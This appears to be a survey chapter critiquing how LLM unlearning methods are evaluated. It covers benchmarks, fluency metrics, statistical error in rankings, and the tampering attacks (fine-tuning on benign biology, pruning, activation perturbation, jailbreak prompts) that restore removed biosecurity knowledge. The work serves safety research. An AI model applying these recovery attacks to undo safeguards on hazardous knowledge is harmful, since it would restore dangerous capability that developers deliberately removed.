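SUITE measures forgetting with 25 facts per topic. It tests each fact directly, in reverse (the question gives the fact and the answer is the event) and indirectly, without naming the event. Every question has 15 rewordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it under any of them.

Peleg and colleagues first unlearned the Challenger disaster using simpler data modelled on an older benchmark, with only direct forget questions and retain questions about nearby topics. On that benchmark's own test, forgetting looked good. SUITE gave a different picture for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

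| Method | Facts still revealed | General knowledge | Same question form | Shared name | Tier 0 | Tiers 6–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 86% | 36% | 70% | 44% | 47.6% |
| GradDiff | 16% | 64% | 6% | 42% | 0% | 18.8% |
| NPO | 96% | 85% | 26% | 58% | 16% | 38.0% |
| RMU | 100% | 84% | 34% | 56% | 0% | 44.8% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 87% | 36% | 70% | 0% | 43.2% |

JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, trains the model to politely refuse questions about the material to be forgotten and to match the original model on everything else. The models trained with NPO, RMU and JensUn++ all kept their general knowledge but lost most or all of the original model's knowledge of the shuttle itself. The RMU model did worst overall, because it lost the harmless facts about the shuttle and still gave all 25 target facts under some wording. It reacted to "Challenger" but not to "challenger",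 which suggests it had learned to respond to a string of characters more than to a subject.

Better training data repaired much of this. When Peleg and colleagues trained GradDiff on SUITE's own retain questions, average retain accuracy rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the original model, and the share of facts still revealed fell from 16% to 4%. With the same data, NPO forgot much more but retained slightly less, and RMU still revealed everything. The tier 0 scores move in steps of four points, which suggests about 25 questions, so small differences between methods on that tier mean little.

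SUITE tests robustness only in limited ways. Peleg and colleagues tried prompts unlike any in training, including translations, role-play and jailbreaks, and these revealed at most two percentage points more of the facts. They also fine-tuned the unlearned models on the retain set, and JensUn++ still revealed the least. Fine-tuning on the retain set is a much weaker test than relearning from forget examples, the attack that SAM and TAR are meant to resist.

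### Why multiple-choice tests can't detect broken text

The usual scoring ignores every token except A, B, C and D. Suppose a model gives 97% probability to a meaningless symbol, 1.5% to B and 0.5% to each of the other letters. The evaluator records B. If B is correct, the model gets full marks, even though it would almost always write the symbol.

Jang and colleagues let unlearned Zephyr models answer biosecurity questions in their own words. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers began with a valid letter, compared with 90% of the ELM model's. About 40% of the RMU model's valid answers were correct, so part of its apparent forgetting came from failing to give a valid answer.

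MMLU has a second blind spot, since few of its questions concern the removed topic, where the text is most likely to break. Peleg and colleagues unlearned all four SUITE topics one after another and counted how many answers to forget questions were gibberish:

| Method, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Gibberish answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4% | 58.0% |
| GradDiff | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| PDU | 79.6% | 58.5% |
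| JensUn | 77.2% | 58.9% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| JensUn++ | 0.0% | 57.8% |

MMLU scores can miss a loss of fluency. One unlearned model wrote gibberish 77% of the time but scored higher on MMLU than the original. After unlearning with GradDiff, Ministral-3B wrote gibberish 94% of the time with no loss on MMLU.

A developer might tolerate gibberish in answer to a question about weapons, but it matters more when a nurse asks about an ordinary infection and the model treats the question as part of the forbidden topic. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* traces the broken text to RMU flooding the model's activations with junk in hazardous contexts. Removing the junk made the model mostly coherent again and restored much of the hazardous knowledge. RMU's forgetting therefore works partly by making the output incoherent.

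### Perplexity and judged conversation

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives probability p to each of the n tokens in the text, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of log p)

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Most unlearning papers compute the unlearned model's perplexity on human text such as WikiText. This tests whether the model can still predict good writing, but doesn't test the quality of the text it generates.

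Reverse perplexity measures the fluency of the unlearned model's own writing. The model answers questions about the removed topic, and a different model computes the perplexity of the answers. Gibberish usually scores high, but a model that keeps repeating one word can look fluent because repetition is easy to predict. Peleg and colleagues therefore also measure the entropy of two- and three-word sequences, which is low when phrases repeat.

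Judged conversation benchmarks such as MT-Bench catch repetition and nonsense, but only on the general subjects they cover. After RMU, Zephyr's MT-Bench score fell from 7.3 to 7.2, while the reverse perplexity of its answers on removed topics was four times as high.

Counting gibberish answers on the removed topic is the most direct check, but it misses fluent falsehoods. In Peleg and colleagues' experiments, an NPO model generated a made-up scandal when asked about a singer's personal crisis. I think that is worse than gibberish because a reader might believe it.

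### ELM: making fluency a goal

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, introduced erasure of language memory (ELM), which trains a model towards text that a novice might write. For each forget passage, they run the original model three times: with no introduction, with an introduction presenting the writer as an expert in the topic, and with one presenting a novice. The target probability of each next token is proportional to:

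original probability × (probability after the novice introduction / probability after the expert introduction)^η

where η sets the strength. Suppose the original gives a technical term 60% and a plain word 40%. The expert introduction changes these to 80% and 20%, and the novice introduction to 40% and 60%. With η = 1, the products are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the targets become 20% for the technical term and 80% for the plain word.

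The training loss has three parts:

- The erase loss moves the model towards these targets on forget text.
- The retain loss keeps its predictions on other text close to the original's.
- The fluency loss has the original model write continuations of forget prompts using the adjusted probabilities, then trains the unlearned model to reproduce them.

Only small adapters in the early layers change. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B, with lower reverse perplexity meaning more predictable text.

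| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | MT-Bench | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 58.5% | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| RMU | 30.5% | 57.5% | 7.2 | 24.8 |
| RepNoise | 29.7% | 53.3% | 6.6 | 25.0 |
| ELM | 29.7% | 56.6% | 7.1 | 10.9 |
| ELM without the fluency loss | 27.6% | 55.7% | 6.6 | 29.8 |
| ELM with random targets | 51.3% | 58.4% | 6.7 | 9.5 |

Removing the fluency loss nearly tripled reverse perplexity and turned answers on the removed topic into gibberish, but MMLU fell by less than a point, so multiple-choice scores alone would barely have shown the damage.

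In the last row, reverse perplexity fails as a measure of fluency. Gandikota and colleagues replaced the erase targets with random values and the fluency text with unrelated encyclopaedia passages. In their sample answer, the resulting model repeats one meaningless word with a number beside it, yet its reverse perplexity was better than full ELM's.

Results on other models are less favourable to ELM. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ELM had a reverse perplexity of 7.4, compared with 3.0 for RMU and 3.6 for the original. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, all three unlearned models scored better than the original's 9.1, including an RMU model that had lost 22 points of MMLU. The evidence that ELM writes more fluently than its rivals is therefore strong only on Zephyr. On two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the fluency loss was unnecessary.

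Fluent text can also lack meaningful content. Asked how the genomes of two virus families affect vaccine development, the ELM model replied in readable English that "maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant", then said the subject sounded too dangerous. The question was about vaccines, so the failure is also a loss of benign science. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that ELM sometimes writes incoherently and does worse on adjacent concepts. They describe the loss on nearby MMLU subjects as slight for both ELM and RMU, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse in virology that Li and colleagues measured.

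Rosati and colleagues found that ELM is also not robust to fine-tuning. A developer could add SpecDef, which would probably preserve ELM's fluency but would block harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful.

### How much neighbouring loss is unavoidable?

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish unavoidable ripple effects from incidental ones. A model can rebuild a removed ability from harmless pieces of knowledge, so removing the ability completely would mean removing those pieces too. Other losses happen only because two subjects often appear in the same documents, and a better method or retain set could prevent them.

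Much of the loss reported so far looks avoidable. GradDiff recovered most of its retained knowledge when Peleg and colleagues gave it better data. RNA sharply raised one model's college biology scores while weakening the forgetting only slightly. But even JensUn++, trained on data that marks the boundary in detail, scored 2.7 to 9.4 points below the original model on tier 0 after unlearning all four topics. Those topics are also easy to separate because 25 listed facts define each one, and nobody has such a list for dangerous biology.

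Deciding which biology to remove is partly a judgement about who should know what. Li and colleagues aim to keep general biology and remove expert-level virology, because they say it leads towards weapons. WMDP-Bio includes 345 questions on viral vectors, which medicine uses for gene therapy. Li and colleagues argue that wide public access to this knowledge has little value and could do harm, but a gene therapy researcher would see a lower score on these questions as damage. There is less room for disagreement about introductory virology, which Li and colleagues say RMU should have kept.

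They consider some hazardous knowledge easier to separate, such as the history of biological weapons programmes. In chemistry, they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss and did no unlearning. In cybersecurity, they warn that removing knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

A robust method that spares ordinary biology may be easier to reverse than one that removes it, because an attacker can build on the general virology the model keeps. A developer who hosts a model can partly avoid this tradeoff by giving most users the unlearned version and approved virologists the original, as Li and colleagues propose. A developer who publishes the weights can't, because releasing the original as well would defeat the purpose of unlearning.

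## Whether the reported tradeoffs can be compared

NPO with SAM kept 51% of Zephyr-7B's above-chance MMLU accuracy, and UNDO kept 80% of Gemma-2-2B's at its chosen setting. These figures don't show that UNDO does less damage, because the two teams started from different models, tested capability differently and attacked with different budgets. Most other teams in this field also made their own choices of model, capability test and attack budget.

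| Source | Base model | Capability test | Attack budget | Compute unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues (SAM) | Zephyr-7B | MMLU, zero-shot | 20–60 forget examples, one to three passes | Unlearning steps |
| Sheshadri and colleagues (LAT) | Zephyr-7B | MMLU and AGIEval | Two forget examples, up to 20 steps | Passes relative to ordinary refusal training |
| Tamirisa and colleagues (TAR) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU without the subjects nearest the topic | 24–26 attacks, hundreds of steps | None, only the type of GPU |
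| Lee and colleagues (UNDO) | Gemma-2-2B | MMLU, five-shot, 40% of the questions | Up to 500 steps, best of several attacks | Share of the steps needed to retrain |
| Xiao and colleagues (MCU) | Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU and WikiText loss | 100 passes over 80% of the facts | Unlearning steps |
| Shilov and colleagues (SGTM) | 254 million parameters, trained from scratch | Prediction error on Wikipedia | Steps until the knowledge is back | Ordinary training that gives the same error |

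A zero-shot prompt contains only the question. A five-shot prompt adds five solved questions, which show the model what an answer should look like, so it may hide some of the damage done by unlearning. This matters little within one paper, where the original and unlearned models are tested the same way. But if a reader takes the original model's score from one paper and the unlearned model's score from another that used a different prompt, the difference caused by the prompts is counted as capability loss.

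The number of questions limits how small a loss anyone can detect. If two models each answer about half of n questions correctly, and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of:

√(0.5 / n)

The standard error of the gap between two models' MMLU scores is 0.6 points on all 14,000 questions, 0.9 points on the 5,600 that Lee and colleagues used, and 7 points on 100. A gap should be about twice the standard error before it is treated as a real difference. Models usually find the same questions hard, which makes the real error somewhat smaller, but a 100-question test still can't detect the two-point drop in NPO's score when SAM is added.

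Attack budgets are harder to compare. Matching step counts isn't enough, since in Rosati and colleagues' sweeps a defence could last 66 steps or 510 depending on the learning rate. Even plain NPO, on the same model and test, scored 0.37 in one paper and 0.49 in another after three passes of relearning.

The compute units can't be converted into one another without details that most papers leave out, such as batch size and passage length.

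### Eight unlearning methods and eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed many of these differences in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same 1,600 forget passages and up to 1,600 passages of WikiText. They saved eight checkpoints per method, at increasing unlearning strengths, and also included the TAR biosecurity model that Tamirisa and colleagues released.

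Their unlearning score for a model M′ made from an original M is:

([WMDP(M) − WMDP(M′)] − [U(M) − U(M′)]) / [WMDP(M) − WMDP(random guessing)]

WMDP is accuracy on the biosecurity questions, and U is general capability:

U = ¼ × MMLU + ¼ × AGIEval + ½ × MT-Bench/10

MT-Bench gets half the weight because it is the only one of the three that tests fluency. The original model scores 0, and a score of 1 means the model guesses on biosecurity and has lost nothing else. Representation rerouting, for example, lowered biosecurity accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and U from about 0.65 to 0.64. Its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96, the highest of the eight.

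The published ranking measures forgetting before any attack. Five of the attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model by perturbing its embeddings or activations, pruning 15% of its weights, or fine-tuning it in one of three ways. The next table applies the ranking's formula to accuracy after the most effective tampering attack, then repeats the calculation with MMLU as the only capability test. Capability is always measured before the attack. The last two columns are calculated from Che and colleagues' rounded averages, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 are not meaningful. PB&J removes the directions in a model's activations that matter most for the text to be forgotten and least for other text.

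| Method | Published score | After the best tampering attack | After that attack, MMLU only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| ELM | 0.95 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GradDiff | 0.17 | −0.77 | −0.20 |
| TAR | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.53 |

TAR is last in the published ranking but first, by a wide margin, in the right-hand column, although the weights are the same. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.8 to 1.2, and Che and colleagues found that it often struggled with basic fluency, but its ten-point loss on MMLU looks tolerable. A paper that reported only MMLU would present TAR as the best robust method here, despite how poorly it converses. ELM drops from second place in the published ranking to near the bottom of the right-hand column because fine-tuning restored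 all of its biosecurity accuracy.

The formula also treats one point of forgetting as equal to one point of capability. A developer worried about biological weapons might accept losing much more capability for the same amount of forgetting, while a developer of a customer-service model would want to lose less. Because the right weighting depends on the developer, the separate scores are more useful than the total.

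Two choices in the set-up probably hurt the robust methods. Che and colleagues picked each method's checkpoint by its score before the attacks, so a checkpoint that unlearned slightly less but resisted attacks better would be left out of the table. They also trained their own TAR models with 200 outer steps and 16-step simulated attacks, while Tamirisa and colleagues used 750 outer steps and 64-step attacks. The released TAR model was also a candidate, but it apparently scored no higher.

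The attack budgets were small. Che and colleagues say their fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, although their list of settings goes up to 50 steps and 400 examples. One step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised biosecurity accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised TAR's accuracy by more than ten points.

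The eleven attacks also overlap, so they amount to fewer than eleven independent tests. Across the 65 models, success rates for the five prompt attacks correlated at between 0.78 and 0.97, so a model that resists one usually resists the others. Three underlying components explained 89% of the variation in all eleven. Fine-tuning on biology text followed a different pattern from the other attacks, and the better of its two versions matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Excellent results against several kinds of prompt are therefore close to a single result, and they can't replace a fine-tuning test.

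### Safety multiplied by capability

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, wanted a score that covers the whole attack and not just its end, because a model that holds out for 400 steps is harder to attack than one that gives way at step 50. They fine-tune each model for 500 steps, test it every 100 steps, and calculate the tamper resistance integral:

integral, from step 0 to step T, of safety(t) × capability(t)

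Safety is one minus accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Capability is the average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC's school science questions. Multiplying the two at each step means a model scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time. The published scores are all below 0.4, so Dahlgren and Muhamed must have divided the integral by the number of steps.

They averaged results over four attacks and ranked eleven models, including:

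| Rank | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-3-Mini, undefended | 0.358 |
| 3 | Llama 3 8B with LAT | 0.321 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 0.316 |
| 6 | Llama 3 8B with rerouting | 0.297 |
| 10 | Llama 3.2 1B, undefended | 0.194 |
| 11 | Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

The text gives TAR's score as 0.161 instead. It is last either way.

Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that the LAT model outperforms the undefended baseline. The lead is 0.005, and the test used 100 questions per benchmark. Suppose a model has a safety of 0.50 and a capability of 0.63, which multiply to about the undefended Llama's score. Safety then has a standard error of 0.05. Capability, averaged over 300 questions, has one of about 0.028. The standard error of the product is roughly:

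√((0.63 × 0.05)² + (0.50 × 0.028)²) ≈ 0.034

This is seven times LAT's lead. Testing at six points along the attack doesn't reduce the error much, because each test uses the same 100 questions. Comparing two models on the same questions cancels some of the error, but not nearly enough to distinguish 0.321 from 0.316.

Changing the attack settings can also move a score by more than the gap between two models. Halving the attacker's batch size from eight examples to four lowered the undefended Llama's score from 0.314 to 0.292, which would have put it behind the rerouted model instead of ahead. Dahlgren and Muhamed call the rankings robust because this drop of 0.022 is small beside the full range of 0.145 to 0.358. That is fair for TAR, which scores far below everything else, but not for the order of the undefended Llama and the rerouted model.

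### How an undefended model can win

The product rewards a model for not knowing biology, whatever the reason. For example, a weak model that has had no unlearning might correctly answer 40% of the biosecurity questions and 55% of the general ones, and score 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33. A strong model, also without unlearning, might answer 75% and 85%, and score 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.21. The weak model would look far more tamper-resistant, though neither has any defense against tampering. Phi-3-Mini may have come first for this reason. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully selected synthetic training data made it robust. That would be a similar explanation, since such data may contain little specialist virology.

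The lack of a correction for guessing also distorts the lower end. A model that guesses on every four-option question would score about 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, the same as Llama 3.2 1B and higher than TAR.

TAR scored worse than guessing. Its average safety was 0.917, meaning it answered about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly, and its average capability was 0.144. A model that had only lost its knowledge would get around 25% on these four-option tests. Most likely TAR often failed to write a usable answer, which lowers its score because the test reads the model's written reply instead of comparing the probabilities of the four letters. Tamirisa and colleagues measured 54.7% on MMLU for their main biosecurity model. Part of the gap between that result and 0.144 comes from the fine-tuning, which damages TAR's general ability, and much of the rest probably comes from how the test collects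 answers.

Rerouting and LAT failed to stand out for a simpler reason. The rerouted model in Dahlgren and Muhamed's published configuration was trained to break down when someone makes a harmful request, not to forget biology, and Che and colleagues had tested it as a defence against jailbreaks. The LAT model is probably of the same kind, since its developers' best-known release for Llama 3 is a refusal model. So there was no particular reason to expect either to do worse than the original on multiple-choice biology. The comparison also lacks that original, because the undefended model of the same size is Llama 3.1 and the defended ones are Llama 3.

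The curves of safety and capability over the course of the attack are still useful. Plotting them separately, beside those of the undefended version of the same model, would show the information lost in the integral.

### The attacker's loss and the defender's loss

Hossain and colleagues limit the damage an attack may do to a tenth, measured on MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU. Without that limit, the results can mislead. When they searched only for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning produced a model that scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

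The limit applies to capability lost during the attack, measured from the defended model, so it excludes capability already lost to the defense. The released TAR refusal model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended Llama. Because questions have up to ten options, guessing scores roughly 0.10, so TAR kept only about 23% of the original's above-chance accuracy. Hossain and colleagues attribute eight percentage points of the drop to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers.

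| Model | MMLU-Pro before attack | Lowest score at which an attack still counts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, undefended | 0.45 | 0.405 |
| The same model with TAR | 0.18 | 0.162 |

An attacked TAR model scoring 0.17 would count as a success, even though that is barely better than guessing, while the undefended Llama would have to stay above 0.40. TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score that any attack reached by 0.12, the largest reduction among the five released defences. A reader could not tell from that figure and the 10% limit alone that the defence had destroyed most of the model's capability.

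Measuring the limit from the undefended model wouldn't fix this. Attacks on TAR would then count only if fine-tuning first raised the model's score to 0.405, so a defence could pass by damaging the model too badly for any attack to restore it to that level. The two losses also matter for different reasons. The defender's loss affects every user from the day of release, while the attacker's loss shows whether the recovered capability is worth having.

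The limit is also tight for a test of 560 questions. For TAR, a tenth of the score is about ten questions.

Hossain and colleagues also tuned Booster, a defence designed to weaken the effect of harmful training steps, against a deliberately weak attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, no version of either defence they tuned brought harmfulness below 0.82. A paper could honestly report either result.

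In five of six cases, tuning the defence also reduced its capability loss compared with its developers' default settings. Booster's loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for instance, fell from 14 points on MMLU-Pro to eight. Many comparisons run rival methods at their default settings, which probably overstates the capability loss those methods cause.

All of this concerns models trained to refuse, but the problem with the 10% limit would be the same for unlearned ones.

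### Forgetting, recovery and reasoning

How much a model appears to have forgotten depends on the questions it is asked. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using questions that need two or more steps of reasoning. The questions had six logical structures, such as chaining two facts, eliminating alternatives, or rejecting a claim because its consequence is false. For example, an unlearned model may fail to name an actor's nationality and still name the continent his country is on.

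They measure three things:

- Forget quality is 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before), for each kind of question.
- The recovery rate is the share of successfully forgotten answers that an attack brings back. Robustness is one minus the highest recovery rate.
- Reasoning ability is the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, divided by the original model's score.

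On Llama-3.1-8B, one method's forget quality was 63.5% on chained questions and 27.6% on questions that require working backwards. Some methods made the model better at a type of question it was supposed to fail.

No method did well on forget quality, robustness and reasoning at once, which Qian and colleagues describe as an impossible triangle. PALU, the method from *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, scored 93.0% on forget quality and 87.1% on robustness on Llama-3.1-8B, but it halved the model's reasoning score. RMU kept 99.2% of the reasoning score, but it forgot little and was easy to reverse. The other methods fell in between.

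The evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. The test included no methods designed to survive weight changes, so SAM, TAR, CIR and UNDO might do better or worse. It used three mild recovery attacks, which sample the model's answers repeatedly, repeat key words in the prompt, or store the weights at lower precision. None involves fine-tuning, which Che and colleagues found to be by far the strongest attack, so 87% robustness here isn't equivalent to 87% in a relearning test.

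The recovery rate also counts only questions that the method suppressed, so a method that forgets a few easily forgotten facts is scored on a different set of questions from one that forgets nearly everything. The 93.0% is puzzling because the detailed results for PALU on that model list nothing above 80.6%, though the figures may come from different datasets. The finding that strong forgetting accompanied heavy losses in reasoning does agree in direction with the NPO results on WMDP.

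### What OpenUnlearning standardizes

Some of the disagreement between papers comes from differences in their code. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) points out that NPO is formulated differently in the TOFU and MUSE code, so two papers can both report results for "NPO" but have run different methods. It also notes that RMU was originally implemented only for WMDP.

Dorna and colleagues' software combines nine unlearning methods, 16 metrics and the TOFU, MUSE and WMDP benchmarks in one framework, with shared code for loading data and models. It also includes three stress tests: relearning, lowering the precision of the weights, and probing the model's internal layers. Anyone who adds a method can run it on all three benchmarks. The team has also released more than 450 model checkpoints.

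They also tested the metrics by training 30 small models that had learned a set of invented facts and 30 that hadn't, then checking how well each metric distinguished the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A common measure of word overlap scored 0.79, and extraction strength, which Chen and colleagues used for their pruning experiments, scored 0.92. Extraction strength was also the most reliable overall once they included its behaviour under relearning and lower precision.

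Their comparison gave each method 27 tuning trials on TOFU. The overall score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility, so it is low if any one of them is low. Privacy means that the unlearned model is statistically hard to tell from one that never saw the data. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model. The last column is calculated from the published forgetting and utility scores.

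| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Dropping the privacy score from the ranking of eight methods moves GradDiff from last to first and SimNPO from first to sixth. GradDiff forgets far more than a model retrained without the data, which has a forgetting score of only 0.31, and a privacy test can detect the excess. That detectability matters to a developer who has to honour a deletion request. When a developer removes weapons knowledge, it hardly matters whether someone can tell that it was removed, so the ranking without privacy is closer to the right one.

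Neither ranking includes a robustness score. The framework has a relearning test, but Dorna and colleagues used it to evaluate metrics, not unlearning methods, and the 2025 version doesn't include SAM, TAR, LAT or UNDO. The framework can therefore standardize comparisons of forgetting and capability, but the robust methods are still in separate codebases.

### Rankings depend on what is held fixed

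Even within one team's results on one model, the best method depends on the limit. The next table uses Fan and colleagues' biosecurity experiments on Zephyr-7B, which scored about 58.5% on MMLU before unlearning. For each limit, the table lists the method with the highest unlearning effectiveness after three passes of relearning on 20 examples.

| What the developer fixes | Best method | Effectiveness after the attack |
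|---|---|---|
| At most 2 points of MMLU lost | RMU + SAM | 0.41 |
| At most 13 points lost | GradDiff + SAM | 0.53 |
| At most 17 points lost | NPO + SAM | 0.59 |
| Two gradients per training step | NPO + weight averaging | 0.43 |

A paper that allows at most two points of capability loss would report that robust unlearning barely works, but the same paper would report a respectable success if it allowed 17 points.

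Comparing methods at equal compute is harder, because tuning uses compute too. Dorna and colleagues gave every method 27 trials, but the same number of trials can require very different amounts of compute. For NPO, at 250 gradients per run, 27 trials take about 6,750 gradients. For TAR they would take more than 1.6 million. With equal compute, a developer could try about 160 settings of NPO with SAM for each TAR run. The number of settings tried can affect the reported tradeoff. A weaker setting of TAR's λ kept 89% of the model's capability instead of 70%, and a team with enough compute for only one run might never have found it.

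Rankings also depend on how much each model unlearned before the attack. In Xiao and colleagues' biosecurity test, adding SAM to MLP breaking with CIR reduced the accuracy regained through the attack from 7.6 points to 5.5. Accuracy after the attack was still slightly higher with SAM, because that model had forgotten less beforehand. The two measures therefore rank SAM differently, and neither is a clean test of it. A clean test would compare models matched for forgetting before the attack, as Xiao and colleagues did for MCU.

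### What a comparable report needs

A paper on robust unlearning could make its tradeoffs comparable with others at fairly modest expense. The minimum would be:

1. Scores for the original model, the base unlearning method and the robust method, all from the same test code. This separates the base loss from the added loss.
2. The whole of MMLU, with the prompt format stated, plus separate scores for the subjects nearest the removed topic, where averages can hide a collapse.
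3. A test of the model's own writing, on general subjects and on harmless questions near the removed topic. Without it, TAR looks like the best method in Che and colleagues' experiments.
4. Results at several strengths of each method, including at least one comparison at equal capability loss and one at equal forgetting before the attack.
5. The strongest fine-tuning attack from a search over learning rates, with the number of examples, steps and trials. The same search should run on the base method and on the undefended model.
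6. The attacked model's general capability, reported separately from the defended model's.
7. Tokens processed, forwards and backwards, for one run and for the whole tuning search, with GPU-hours and the type of GPU.
8. At least three unlearning runs with different random seeds, since repeated attacks on a single unlearned model say nothing about how much the unlearning itself varies.

The attack search takes the most work. Forty trials against each of three models at two capability limits is 240 fine-tuning runs, though most are short. Comparing a new method with published ones also requires the plain base method's score to match its published score. If it doesn't, the set-ups differ, and the robust scores shouldn't go in one table.
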